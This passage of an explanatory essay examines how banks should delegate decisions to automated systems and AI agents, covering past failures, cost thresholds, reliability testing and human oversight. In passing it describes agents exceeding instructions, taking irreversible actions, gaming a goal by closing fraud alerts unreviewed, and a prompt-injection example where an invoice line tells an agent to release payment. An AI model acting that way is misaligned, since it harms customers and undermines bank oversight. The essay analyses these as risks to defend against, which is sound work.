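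The filter rejected about 188,000 claims from people the CFPB counts as wrongly refused. The findings don't include the number of fraudulent claims it caught, so we can't calculate its error rate. The CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A*, a summary of the case, puts the direct and consequential harm to customers in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $200 million would be more than $1,000 per claim, although some of the harm may have come from the bank's other failings, such as its call centres.

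| | Knight Capital | Bank of America |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | About 4 million trades | About 188,000 rejected claims |
| Average pace | Almost 1,500 a second | One every two minutes |
| Duration | 45 minutes | More than eight months |
| Average loss per wrong action | About $115 | Probably over $1,000 |
| Who lost the money | The firm | Mainly customers |

The filter was slow enough that people could have checked every rejection, given enough staff, but it may have done damage on a similar scale to Knight's router. A bank that worries only about its fastest systems would have overlooked the filter.

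In July 2022, more than a year after the bank stopped relying on the filter, the CFPB fined it $100 million and ordered it to compensate customers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million for failings in the card programme as a whole (OCC, 2022). Together the fines came to less than 0.01% of the bank's $2.5 trillion in assets, whereas Knight's loss left the firm struggling to meet its capital requirements.

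The bank may yet have to pay more. On 18 August 2026 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the main claims brought on behalf of more than 100,000 cardholders and left open the possibility of punitive damages, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026) by Altshuler Berzon, the cardholders' lawyers. They allege that the filter rejected every claim about an unauthorised cash-machine withdrawal. The Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) also reports that the bank must face trial. In June the bank had argued that new evidence of benefits fraud made it impossible to try the case as a class action, according to Perera's *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (2026).

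### What AI agents add

Knight's router could only send orders, and Bank of America's filter could only trigger a rejection and a freeze. An AI agent chooses its actions, so it can make mistakes that nobody programmed into it.

The average loss per wrong action is difficult to estimate, partly because an agent can follow an instruction in a way its author did not intend. If a bank tells an agent to clear the backlog of fraud alerts by morning, the agent can do so by closing them all without reviewing them. The loss therefore depends on everything the agent's tools allow as well as on the task. An agent that only needs to read accounts but has permission to close them could do far more damage than its task suggests.

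Outside banking, AI agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite published incidents and argue that anyone who deploys an agent should now expect this kind of harm, even if they can't predict the details.

Outsiders can also plant instructions for an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives both the bank's instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it may not reliably tell them apart. A fraudster could add a line to an invoice saying that the bank has already verified the supplier and that the agent should release the payment. An ordinary payment program would ignore that line, but an agent might act on it. If the wording works once, the fraudster can exploit the same flaw with a thousand invoices.

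*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's risks shift when its underlying model, tools or access rights change. An agent that once operated within safe limits can therefore exceed them without anyone deciding to give it more authority. Knight's failure was similar. Power Peg itself had not changed in the days before the disaster, but Knight had given a new meaning to the flag that switched it on.

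Many banks rent their language models from suppliers, who can update them on their own schedule. In a credit experiment in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026), a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor with only the new model could not have reproduced the original refusal. The same problem would slow the clean-up after an error, since a bank that can't rerun last month's decisions will struggle to work out which customers it wronged.

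Large banks increasingly let employees build agents on a shared platform. Hsu and colleagues write that BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its platform. They warn that a single fault in a shared platform, such as a template that grants too much access, would appear in every agent built with it. A bank could then have thousands of agents that seem independent but all make the same mistake.

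Agents also work in long sequences of steps, which gives them more chances to go wrong. If an agent takes 20 steps and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of getting them all right, so about 18% of runs will contain at least one error. At 95% per step, that share rises to 64%. To keep it down to 1%, the agent could make only about one mistake in every 2,000 steps.

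These figures assume that errors are independent, which they often won't be. If the same misunderstanding caused every error in a run, 99% reliability per step could mean that 1% of runs were wrong from start to finish and the rest had no errors. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it, and many mistakes don't matter. The 18% is therefore a reason to test complete tasks instead of single steps, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast of how often agents will fail.

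When several agents pass work along a chain, a later one may be unable to detect an earlier error. Han describes a lending process in which one agent gathers an applicant's records, a second summarises the risk and a third makes the decision. If the summary leaves out an important fact about the applicant's income, the third agent can't take it into account. Han proves more generally that if each agent sees only the previous agent's output, the information about the original case can never increase along the chain. If each handoff preserved at most 90% of it, no more than 73% would remain after three. A bank can avoid this problem by giving the last agent the original file, though that agent then has more to read.

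### What banks know about agents' reliability

The 99% in these calculations is an illustration, and banks have no standard source for the real figure. Hsu and colleagues, writing in September 2026, report that finance has no shared framework for describing, validating or benchmarking the reliability of agents, and that each bank and supplier uses its own terms. The lead author, Mike Hsu, was acting head of the OCC when it fined Bank of America, so he has seen what happens when a bank trusts an automated system too much. But he and his colleagues are also proposing their own framework, and they think the lack of one is holding back adoption.

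The experiments published so far measure something narrower than whether an agent makes good decisions. Han ran four studies of whether financial decisions could be reproduced. Two used 32 invented cases in lending, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio management, and the other two used real credit data, with a test set of 1,937 records and a subsample of 32 applications. In the last study, Han found that a system could give perfectly reproducible answers when it could no longer tell applicants apart, just as a system that refuses everyone is perfectly consistent. Neither these studies nor Aldasoro and Desai's cash-management tests can provide the share of wrong actions needed for the loss estimate.

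A bank therefore has to measure that share itself, using the agent's actual tools and permissions, and repeat the test whenever they change. Under a similar proposal from Hsu and colleagues, a bank would state what an agent may do, how independently, in what setting and under which controls, and the claim would lapse after a significant change. Failing a basic safety requirement would also disqualify an agent, even if its average performance was high. That would help with a system that is right for 99 days and disastrous on the hundredth, provided that the tests covered the conditions that made it fail.

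Losses at banks are a poor guide to how safe agents are. Knight lost hundreds of millions of dollars through conventional software, and Bank of America cost others similar sums the same way. Hsu and colleagues treat serious harm from an agent at a regulated institution as a future possibility. But few agents have had the authority to cause a loss on Knight's scale, and only about two firms in the British survey had agents with broad autonomy. A bank may also absorb a small loss without announcing it, or record it as ordinary fraud. Harm to customers can take a long time to become public. Regulators published their findings on Bank of America's filter almost 22 months after the bank introduced it. If an agent began wrongly freezing accounts in the autumn of 2026, the error might not appear in a public order until 2028.

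A lack of reported losses would be more reassuring if banks also published how many AI agents could move money or freeze accounts, how many times the agents did so, and how many of those actions the banks later reversed. Ten million payments with few reversals would be real evidence of reliability if customers could easily report mistakes.

### Customers' own agents

The best-known reports of agents misbehaving in bank accounts concern agents that banks did not deploy. On 22 October, Madison Mills (2026) of Axios reported in *Scoop* that AI agents banks had not vetted were gaining access to American accounts. Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in most cases customers had given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms of service. An agent might use the login to analyse a customer's spending, for example.

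Mills also found what looked like agents acting without the customer's permission. In one example, an agent called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. She said the agents were not hacking into accounts or draining them. Reuters separately reported that large banks were blocking outside agents, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that only Axios reported that some agents had exceeded their instructions. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any such activity on its platforms.

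David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, objected that most of these agents were doing what customers had asked, and that this was "in no way" a cyberattack. He is right that sharing a password with an assistant is very different from having it stolen, but the bank may not be able to tell which has happened. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that a senior bank official told Axios it was hard to distinguish an agent acting with the customer's authority from one that had gone rogue.

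The scale of the problem is unclear. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said the firm was blocking major agents' attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, IBTimes UK reported. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report* quotes him as saying there were "not many" because few people used agents for their finances in that way. These numbers are small for a large brokerage, but they include only the attempts Schwab detected.

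These incidents are weak evidence of how reliable banks' own agents are. A bank can choose its own agent's tools, test the agent before use and switch it off, but it can't do any of this with a customer's agent. It can still block the login or, as Citigroup does, limit outside software to reading account data through approved connections. An agent that logs in at 2:40 a.m. and works through an account faster than any person could looks a lot like a thief. As more customers use agents, a bank's own fraud system, if trained on human behaviour, may wrongly freeze more accounts, even if the bank hasn't changed its code.

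## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of error

Suppose a bank's security system detects a possible intruder near the payment servers at 2:40 a.m. It can shut down the payments service immediately, or it can call an analyst and wait. Waiting gives a real intruder more time, but shutting down on a false alarm stops customers' payments for no reason. The bank has to decide in advance which mistake it would rather risk, and a short calculation can help.

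### When to act before a person can look

Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and D the extra loss if action on a real one waits for a person. Acting at once costs F whenever the alarm is false, so the average cost per alarm is (1 − q) × F. Waiting costs D whenever the alarm is real, an average of q × D. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when q × D is greater than (1 − q) × F, or equivalently when

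q > F / (F + D)

If a needless shutdown costs the bank $2 million in overtime and lost business, and waiting for an analyst during a real attack costs an extra $40 million, the system should shut the service down whenever the chance of an attack is above 2/(2 + 40), or 4.8%. At a 5% chance, 19 out of 20 shutdowns would be needless, but those 19 would cost $38 million in total, less than the $40 million from one delayed response.

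Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing H with F and B with D gives the bank's formula. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very probable, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

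The formula assumes that the analyst would decide correctly. But an analyst may dismiss a real attack or order a needless shutdown, and both mistakes make waiting less attractive. If analysts dismiss one real attack in ten, which then costs $100 million instead of $40 million, and shut the service down for one false alarm in five, the threshold falls from 4.8% to 3.4%.

The formula also assumes that a real attack needs the same action whether a person or a machine decides. But an analyst might have stopped the attack by disconnecting one server. If shutting down the whole service costs $10 million more than that, the threshold rises to about 6.3%, because acting at once wastes money even when the attack is real.

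A bank can also easily get q, the chance that an alarm is real, wrong. Suppose a supplier says that its detector catches 99% of intruders and wrongly flags only 1% of honest logins. If 100 of a million logins come from intruders, the detector will flag 99 of them along with 9,999 honest ones, so q is just under 1%. That is far too low to justify shutting down the payments service, but it may be enough to justify locking the account. If a wrongly locked account costs $50 and a delay costs $20,000, the threshold for locking it is only 0.25%.

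The bank must also use the same definition of a real attack for q and D. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine, where doctors can count the same outcome twice, once in the probability of a disease and again in the harm it does. A bank is more likely to combine the chance of any intrusion with the loss from the worst one. If only one real intrusion in ten would have cost $40 million and the rest nothing, D is $4 million and the threshold is 33%. A bank that set D at $40 million would use a threshold of 4.8% and shut down far too often.

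A smaller first step may be better than either a full shutdown or waiting. Suppose disconnecting one server costs $100,000 if the alarm is false and prevents $32 million of the $40 million loss if it is real. That step is worth taking if the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.3%. Shutting down everything else would cost another $1.9 million on a false alarm and save at most the remaining $8 million, so it should wait for an analyst unless the chance of an attack exceeds 19%. The bank can therefore have good reason to let the AI take the first step and leave the second to a person.

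The case for delegation also depends on how long the analyst takes. If the $40 million loss builds up evenly over 20 minutes, each minute of delay costs $2 million in a real attack. With an 8% chance of an attack, delay costs an average of $160,000 a minute, while acting at once costs an average of $1.84 million. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if an analyst can decide within about 11 minutes. Real losses are rarely this even, since they can jump when the intruder reaches another system, but the bank can still use the calculation to compare the cost of a night shift with the cost of false alarms.

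### Losses that fall on customers

The $2 million in the example covers only the bank's own losses. A needless shutdown could also leave customers unable to pay rent or staff. If it causes them $3 million of harm, F is $5 million and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 11.1%.

Suppose the system estimates an 8% chance of an attack. Acting at once costs the bank $1.84 million on average and waiting costs it $3.2 million, so a bank that considers only its own losses will want the system to act. But acting at once also costs customers $2.76 million on average, which brings the total to $4.6 million and makes waiting better for the bank and its customers together. Whenever the chance of an attack is between 4.8% and 11.1%, a bank that ignores its customers' losses will let the system act when waiting would be better.

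Bank of America's fraud filter shows how strong this incentive can be. The bank itself stood to lose little from a wrongful freeze and much from a delayed one, so even weak evidence of fraud could seem to justify freezing an account. That calculation left out the harm to cardholders, which was enormous for one who lost a home.

Delay can also harm customers, which lowers the threshold for a shutdown again. An intruder who stays in the network longer may steal customers' money or data as well as the bank's. The table shows how the threshold depends on whose losses the bank counts.

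| Losses counted | F | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own | $2 million | $40 million | 4.8% |
| Plus $3 million of harm to customers from a false alarm | $5 million | $40 million | 11.1% |
| Plus $60 million of harm to customers from a delayed response | $5 million | $100 million | 4.8% |

Counting customers' losses raises the threshold only if customers bear a larger share of the cost of false alarms than of the cost of delay. If they bear a larger share of the cost of delay, a bank that ignores those losses delegates too little. This can happen with scams. A bank that doesn't have to refund customers tricked into paying criminals gains little by stopping those payments, but has to deal with complaints when it holds legitimate ones.

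Adding up dollars also gives the same total for $100 lost by each of 30,000 customers as for $100,000 lost by each of 30, although people in the second group could lose their homes. In the model from Djulbegovic and colleagues, a patient can give the harm of treatment more or less weight than the harm of the disease. A bank could similarly count each dollar of harm to customers twice. In the shutdown example, F would become $8 million and the threshold would be 16.7%. There is no correct weight to look up, so someone at the bank has to choose one and be able to defend it.

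### When to refer a payment to a reviewer

A bank may have time for a person to check some payments but not enough staff to check them all. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should leave a case unclassified. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, describe the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from deciding is greater than the cost of abstaining. For a bank, abstaining means referring the payment to a reviewer.

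Suppose a fraud system has to release or refuse payments, a wrong decision costs $900 on average, and a review costs $9, including the inconvenience of the wait. The bank should refer a payment for review when the chance of error exceeds 1%, because the expected loss (the chance of error × $900) is then more than $9. This assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60%, reviewing a wrong decision saves an average of $540, and the threshold rises to about 1.7%.

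Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If they do so 1% of the time, the threshold rises again, to about 3.3%. Poor reviewers make it sensible to leave more decisions to the machine, as mistaken analysts did in the shutdown example. The machine may still not be good enough, and the bank may do better to improve the reviews.

Suppose the system handles 20,000 payments a day, with a 0.1% chance of error on 19,000 of them and a 4% chance on the other 1,000. Without reviews, the bank should expect 59 errors a day, costing about $53,000. Having people review the 1,000 doubtful payments costs $9,000 and, if they catch every error, prevents errors that would cost $36,000. If they catch only 60%, it still prevents $21,600 in losses. Reviewing all 20,000 payments would cost $180,000, more than three times the cost of all the errors. A bank that requires human review of every payment may therefore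 spend a lot of money checking decisions that were almost certainly right.

Human review can easily become the main expense of running an AI agent. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service AI agent, and use of the language model another 20% to 25%. Pan's employer benefits when companies automate more, and answering customers' questions is very different from releasing payments, but the figures suggest that banks need to account for the cost of review.

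The 1% threshold uses an average loss, so the bank should not apply it to every payment. A wrong decision about a $90,000 transfer may cost a hundred times as much as one about a $900 transfer. If it does, the bank should refer the larger transfer when the chance of error exceeds 0.01%. Wrongly releasing a payment may also cost much more or much less than wrongly refusing it.

Franc and colleagues point out that the cost of abstaining can be hard to state, for example when it is in different units from the cost of an error. A bank may struggle to put a monetary value on a customer's afternoon of worry. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. The bank can limit the average loss on the payments the machine decides, and let the machine decide as many as possible within that limit. Or it can fix the share of payments the machine must decide, perhaps because there are only enough reviewers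 for the rest, and minimise the loss on that share. They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system refers the cases with the highest expected loss.

If a bank has so few reviewers that it refers only payments with more than a 5% chance of error, it is skipping reviews that would save up to $45 each. Since a review costs $9, the bank should hire more reviewers unless it believes they are much less accurate than it has assumed.

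### How authority affects the people who check

The calculations so far treat a reviewer's accuracy as fixed. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it depends on who has the final say. In their economic model, an employer wants the best of several options. An AI finds that option with some probability and otherwise finds nothing. An employee can also investigate, but this takes effort, and the employee may prefer a slightly different option. For example, a fraud investigator might refuse a borderline payment to avoid blame for releasing it. Whichever of the two has authority chooses the option it found, or follows the other's recommendation if it found nothing.

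When the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only if the AI finds nothing, so the employee has less reason to make an effort and may stop paying attention. Keeping the employee in charge encourages more effort, but the employee's preferences then prevail more often, and the employer has to weigh one against the other.

The table applies their formulas to an invented case in which the best option is worth 100 to the bank and the employee's favourite is worth 90. The employee values the bank's best option half as much as that favourite.

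| How often the AI finds the best option | Value to the bank if the AI has authority | Value to the bank if the employee has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | 90 |
| 40% of the time | 72 | 80 |
| 95% of the time | 95 | 92 |

In this case a mediocre AI leaves the bank worse off than no AI, even if the employee has final authority. With an AI that succeeds 40% of the time, the employee finds the answer 60% of the time when the AI has authority and 80% when the employee does. Without any AI, the employee always finds it. No real investigator is that diligent, so the example exaggerates the loss, but it shows how a bank could add a tool that works fairly well and get worse decisions overall.

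Athey and colleagues also show that giving the AI authority is always better once its reliability is high enough relative to how closely the employee's interests match the employer's. In the example, the threshold is a 90% success rate. They call such a system replacement AI if it is good enough to take over the work eventually. If the AI is weaker but people stay diligent as it improves, the employer should leave people in charge and keep improving the AI, an arrangement the researchers call augmentation AI.

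Athey and colleagues also describe two stranger types, unreliable AI and antagonistic AI. An employer might deliberately use a less reliable AI than it could, so that employees keep working hard when the AI has the final say. Or it might choose an antagonistic AI, whose recommendations employees particularly dislike, so that they investigate to avoid having to follow them. A bank would have trouble explaining to a customer who lost money why it had chosen a worse fraud system to keep its staff alert. Paying or training reviewers differently would be easier to defend. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2020), Athey emphasised that organisations need to change how they motivate people whose work AI partly does.

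Better incentives may not be enough if people lose focus even when they want to do well. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business says people "just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks". A bonus for catching errors might motivate a lazy reviewer, but it would do less for one who has lost focus after looking at 400 correct decisions in a row.

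The model leaves out much of what makes bank decisions critical. It has no deadlines, so a person's slowness does no harm. In its basic version, the AI either finds the best option or detects that it has found nothing, so it never makes a confident mistake. In a second version, the AI can recommend a worse option, but it cannot repeat the error thousands of times before anyone notices. The model is useful for deciding who should investigate a difficult case, but it offers little guidance on a system that could empty accounts overnight.

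### Rare losses that a bank could not survive

Both the threshold rule and Chow's rule compare average costs. This makes sense for card payments, because a bank makes millions of such decisions and the good and bad results largely even out. It makes much less sense when one bad result could close the bank.

Suppose an AI agent would save a small bank $5,000 a day, but has a one in 100,000 chance each day of causing a $400 million loss. The average loss is $4,000 a day, so by expected value the bank should use the agent. Over ten years it would save about $18 million, with a 3.6% chance of losing $400 million. But if the bank can absorb only $300 million in losses, it is accepting a 3.6% chance of failure for savings that would add little to its profits.

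Its shareholders might accept that gamble if the bank were one of a hundred companies they owned. Customers and creditors would have less reason to, because they would share the damage and get little of the $18 million. Here again, the bank gives too little weight to losses that others bear, because its owners can't lose more than they have invested.

Such a loss also doesn't show up in an average until it happens. Knight Capital's records before August 2012 would not have shown that its router could lose over $460 million in a morning. A bank can limit the loss that any one system could cause, and refuse to delegate beyond that limit however good the average looks. Setting the limit doesn't require an estimate of how likely the loss is, but it requires a good understanding of everything the system can do.

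### Confidence scores that are wrong

Chow's rule also depends on knowing the chance of error for each payment. A system's confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often its decisions are wrong. For example, about one in 100 of the decisions it scores at a 1% chance of error should be wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

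Suppose the fraud system gives each of 10,000 payments a 0.5% chance of error, but the true figure is 3%. The bank lets the system decide them all, expecting 50 errors at a cost of $45,000. It gets 300 errors, which cost $270,000. Reviewing every payment without error would have cost $90,000. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and referrals when the probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each type of case, which worked better in tests on satellite and similar images. A bank could set different thresholds for payments to new and known payees if the scores are too optimistic for only one group.

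The bank can check calibration by comparing old scores with outcomes, but it often doesn't learn them. If it refuses a payment and the customer gives up without complaining, the refusal may look correct in the records. The bank can release a small random sample of payments it would normally refuse and see which turn out to be fraudulent. This costs money, though it may be cheaper than relying on an untested score.

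Agents are harder still, because a language model's stated confidence, such as 95%, may have no reliable connection to how often it is right. Hsu and colleagues say a bank should test the accuracy of an agent's confidence, but only "where measurable". A bank shouldn't use an agent's confidence to decide which cases a person sees until it has measured that accuracy.

### How much testing a new agent needs

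A bank may not know how confident a new agent should be or how often it fails. Systemic Risk Centre (2025) lists several features of generative AI that make ordinary bank risk management difficult, including unexplained inner workings and behaviour that nobody designed. A trial with no failures is some evidence that the agent is reliable, but usually weaker evidence than people expect.

Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them of the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were 3/n, the chance of no failures in n independent trials would be about 5%. The rule works for more than 30 trials, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The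 Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate for large numbers of trials.

To show that an agent fails less than once in a million decisions, a bank needs about three million representative decisions without a failure. At 20,000 a day, that takes 150 days. If the agent fails once during the trial, the bank needs about 4.7 million decisions in total.

Whether a failure rate of one in a million is good enough depends on what each failure costs. At 20,000 decisions a day, that rate means one failure every 50 days on average. If each costs $900, the bank loses $18 a day. If each costs $40 million, it loses $800,000 a day. To cut that loss to $1,000 a day, the bank would need a failure rate of about one in 800 million, and proving that rate would take 2.4 billion decisions, or almost 330 years at 20,000 a day.

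Engineers have known for decades that software reliability is hard to measure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that standard statistical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing for software on which lives depend. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but accepts that it is unlikely to be practical in every case. In banking, measurement is practical when individual failures cost the bank little. About 300 decisions without an error are enough to put the error rate below 1%, and a bank could check that many in a day or two.

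The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Many software failures aren't, because one changed date format can make every decision that day wrong. For such faults, 20,000 decisions in a day are closer to one trial than to 20,000. Even 150 days without a failure then show only that failures occur on less than about 2% of days, which could still mean seven days a year. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) develops more conservative methods for tests that may not be independent. A bank can also test unusual conditions instead of waiting for them, but only those it thinks of.

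A change to the underlying model may restart the count, because the old evidence may no longer apply. In two examples from Hsu and colleagues, evidence expires after a month even if nothing changes. At 20,000 decisions a day, a month provides only about 600,000, enough to show a failure rate below one in 200,000. If the bank had to start again every month, it could never show a rate below one in a million from live decisions alone.

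Discarding all earlier test evidence after every update may be too strict. If an update changes only how an agent formats its reports, most of the old evidence should still apply. Hsu and colleagues list two related open questions: which changes need a full new evaluation, and how many times a bank should repeat a test when an agent's behaviour varies or its errors could be serious. Knowledge of similar agents may also reduce the testing needed, and Winkler and colleagues consider how to use prior knowledge when there have been no failures. But that knowledge is weakest for a new kind of agent, where the bank needs it most.

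### Deciding without knowing the failure rate

If banks had to prove a tiny failure rate before delegating any decision, they would delegate very little, and customers would suffer from the delays. Requiring such proof also holds machines to a higher standard than people. Banks don't test a new cash manager on three million payments, but give the employee limited authority and extend it as trust grows.

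A bank can do much the same with an agent, beginning with a trial in which the agent has no live authority. The agent records what it would have done while people or an older system make the real decisions, so its mistakes harm nobody. The bank then compares the two sets of decisions and counts how often the agent would have raised a false alarm, which gives a first estimate of q.

Like a test on last year's records, such a trial doesn't show how others would respond to the agent's actions. The people the agent is compared with may themselves be wrong, so the bank needs to investigate disagreements instead of assuming the agent made the mistake.

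The bank can then give the agent live authority with a hard cap on losses, enforced by software that the agent can't change. Suppose an agent saves $5,000 a day and the cap prevents it from losing more than $50,000 in a day. The agent is worth using unless it reaches the cap on more than one day in ten. By the rule of three, about 30 days without a failure would show that it probably reaches the cap less often than that, even if a single fault could spoil every decision in a day. The bank doesn't need to know the agent's failure rate per decision.

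The argument works only if the cap covers all the serious harm. An agent with a limit on payments could still freeze thousands of accounts, harming mainly customers. The bank would also need to limit freezes, and to count customers' losses when setting that limit. Cao (2026) similarly argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that banks must consider more than an agent's capabilities and establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

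Caps are much less help with an emergency shutdown. A system that can stop the payments service can't have a $50,000 limit, because even one correct shutdown would cost more than that. The bank has to use the threshold instead, but it may not need a precise estimate of q. If a trial suggests that between 20% and 60% of the strongest alarms are real, the system should act on those at once, because even 20% is well above the 11.1% threshold that includes harm to customers. If the range is 5% to 30%, the bank doesn't know enough to justify an automatic shutdown, and could start by letting the system disconnect a single server.

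## Whether a human check catches the machine's mistakes

If a fraud system refers doubtful payments to a reviewer, or a security system disconnects one server and leaves the rest to an analyst, the bank is relying on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. A bank can easily assign someone to do this, but it is harder to make sure that the person catches the machine's mistakes.

### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

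The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance of June 2026 lists six common forms of human oversight. A bank can combine them.

| Form | How it works | Where it might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person approves every decision | Health insurance claims |
| Human on the loop | A person steps in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot that passes frustrated customers to staff |
| AI in the loop | AI monitors performance and alerts people, who respond | A firm with a growing number of AI systems |
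| Human in command | People decide how much autonomy a system has and set its limits | Highly autonomous systems, such as agents |
| Kill switch | People halt the system or reduce its authority | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | People can appeal against a decision | A refused loan |

According to the draft, having a person approve every decision might be appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed. That rules it out for the 2:40 a.m. hold on the £4,800, but it could suit the later decision to release the payment.

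But the advice assumes that a person's approval makes the decision more accurate. If the reviewer agrees with whatever the machine proposes, the check delays the decision without improving it. The draft notes this danger and says that people need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A fraud reviewer who sees only the system's one-line summary lacks the ability. One who needs a manager's permission to stop a payment lacks the authority, and one whose bonus depends on clearing 30 cases an hour has a strong incentive to approve them.

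The draft also recommends that staff who monitor a system after launch should not have helped build it, and that firms should investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. Both are sensible, though a reviewer may approve every recommendation because the agent is very good.

The Board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board strengthened its recommendations on agents, citing feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents pose. The Board now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the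 amount of oversight still depends on how important and risky the use is and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

The draft already suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for transactions above a certain value. A bank might let an agent pay known suppliers up to $10,000 and require it to ask before paying more, adding a payee or doing anything it can't undo. But an agent told to clear a backlog quickly could pay a $36,000 invoice in four instalments of $9,000 without asking anyone. The limit should therefore apply to the total the agent has recently paid that supplier.

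The Board also dropped its advice to adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they get new tools or prompts.

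The change matters because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may draw the wrong conclusions from its work. An employee who handles difficult fraud cases well can probably be trusted to copy an account number correctly, but an agent that handles those cases well may still copy the number wrong.

### How many reviewers a bank needs

If a bank's systems raise 10,000 alerts a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 333 hours a day. That is about 42 people on eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Alerts also arrive at weekends and on holidays, so if each person works 220 days a year, the bank has to employ about 69 people.

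Alerts don't arrive evenly either. If 2,500 come in one hour during a wave of scams, all 42 reviewers would get through 1,260 and leave 1,240 waiting. The bank has to keep spare reviewers for such hours, accept the delay or let reviewers spend less time on each case.

A bank with ten reviewers can give each of the 10,000 alerts 29 seconds, or give the riskiest 480 ten minutes each. The second option is usually better, because in ten minutes a reviewer can phone the customer and learn something that isn't in the system's data, whereas 29 seconds is only enough to read the system's output. Risk-based triggers make this possible by leaving most alerts unreviewed, but the bank should still check a random sample of those to see whether the triggers are missing anything.

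The cost of reviewers also puts pressure on a bank to reduce oversight later. In McKinsey's figures for a customer-service agent, human oversight was most of the running cost. Halving the price of the model would save at most an eighth of the total, while cutting a third of the reviewing would save almost a quarter, so a manager with a savings target would look for savings in reviewing first.

### What happens when people check a machine

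The experiment closest to bank lending comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its report *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes a study in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a generic AI that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair.

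The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, although the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

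This is strong evidence that a bank can't rely on loan officers to correct a biased model without help, but weaker evidence about other mistakes. Discrimination is much harder to spot than a payment with three extra zeros, because each refusal may look reasonable and the pattern appears only across many applications.

People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the visible gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

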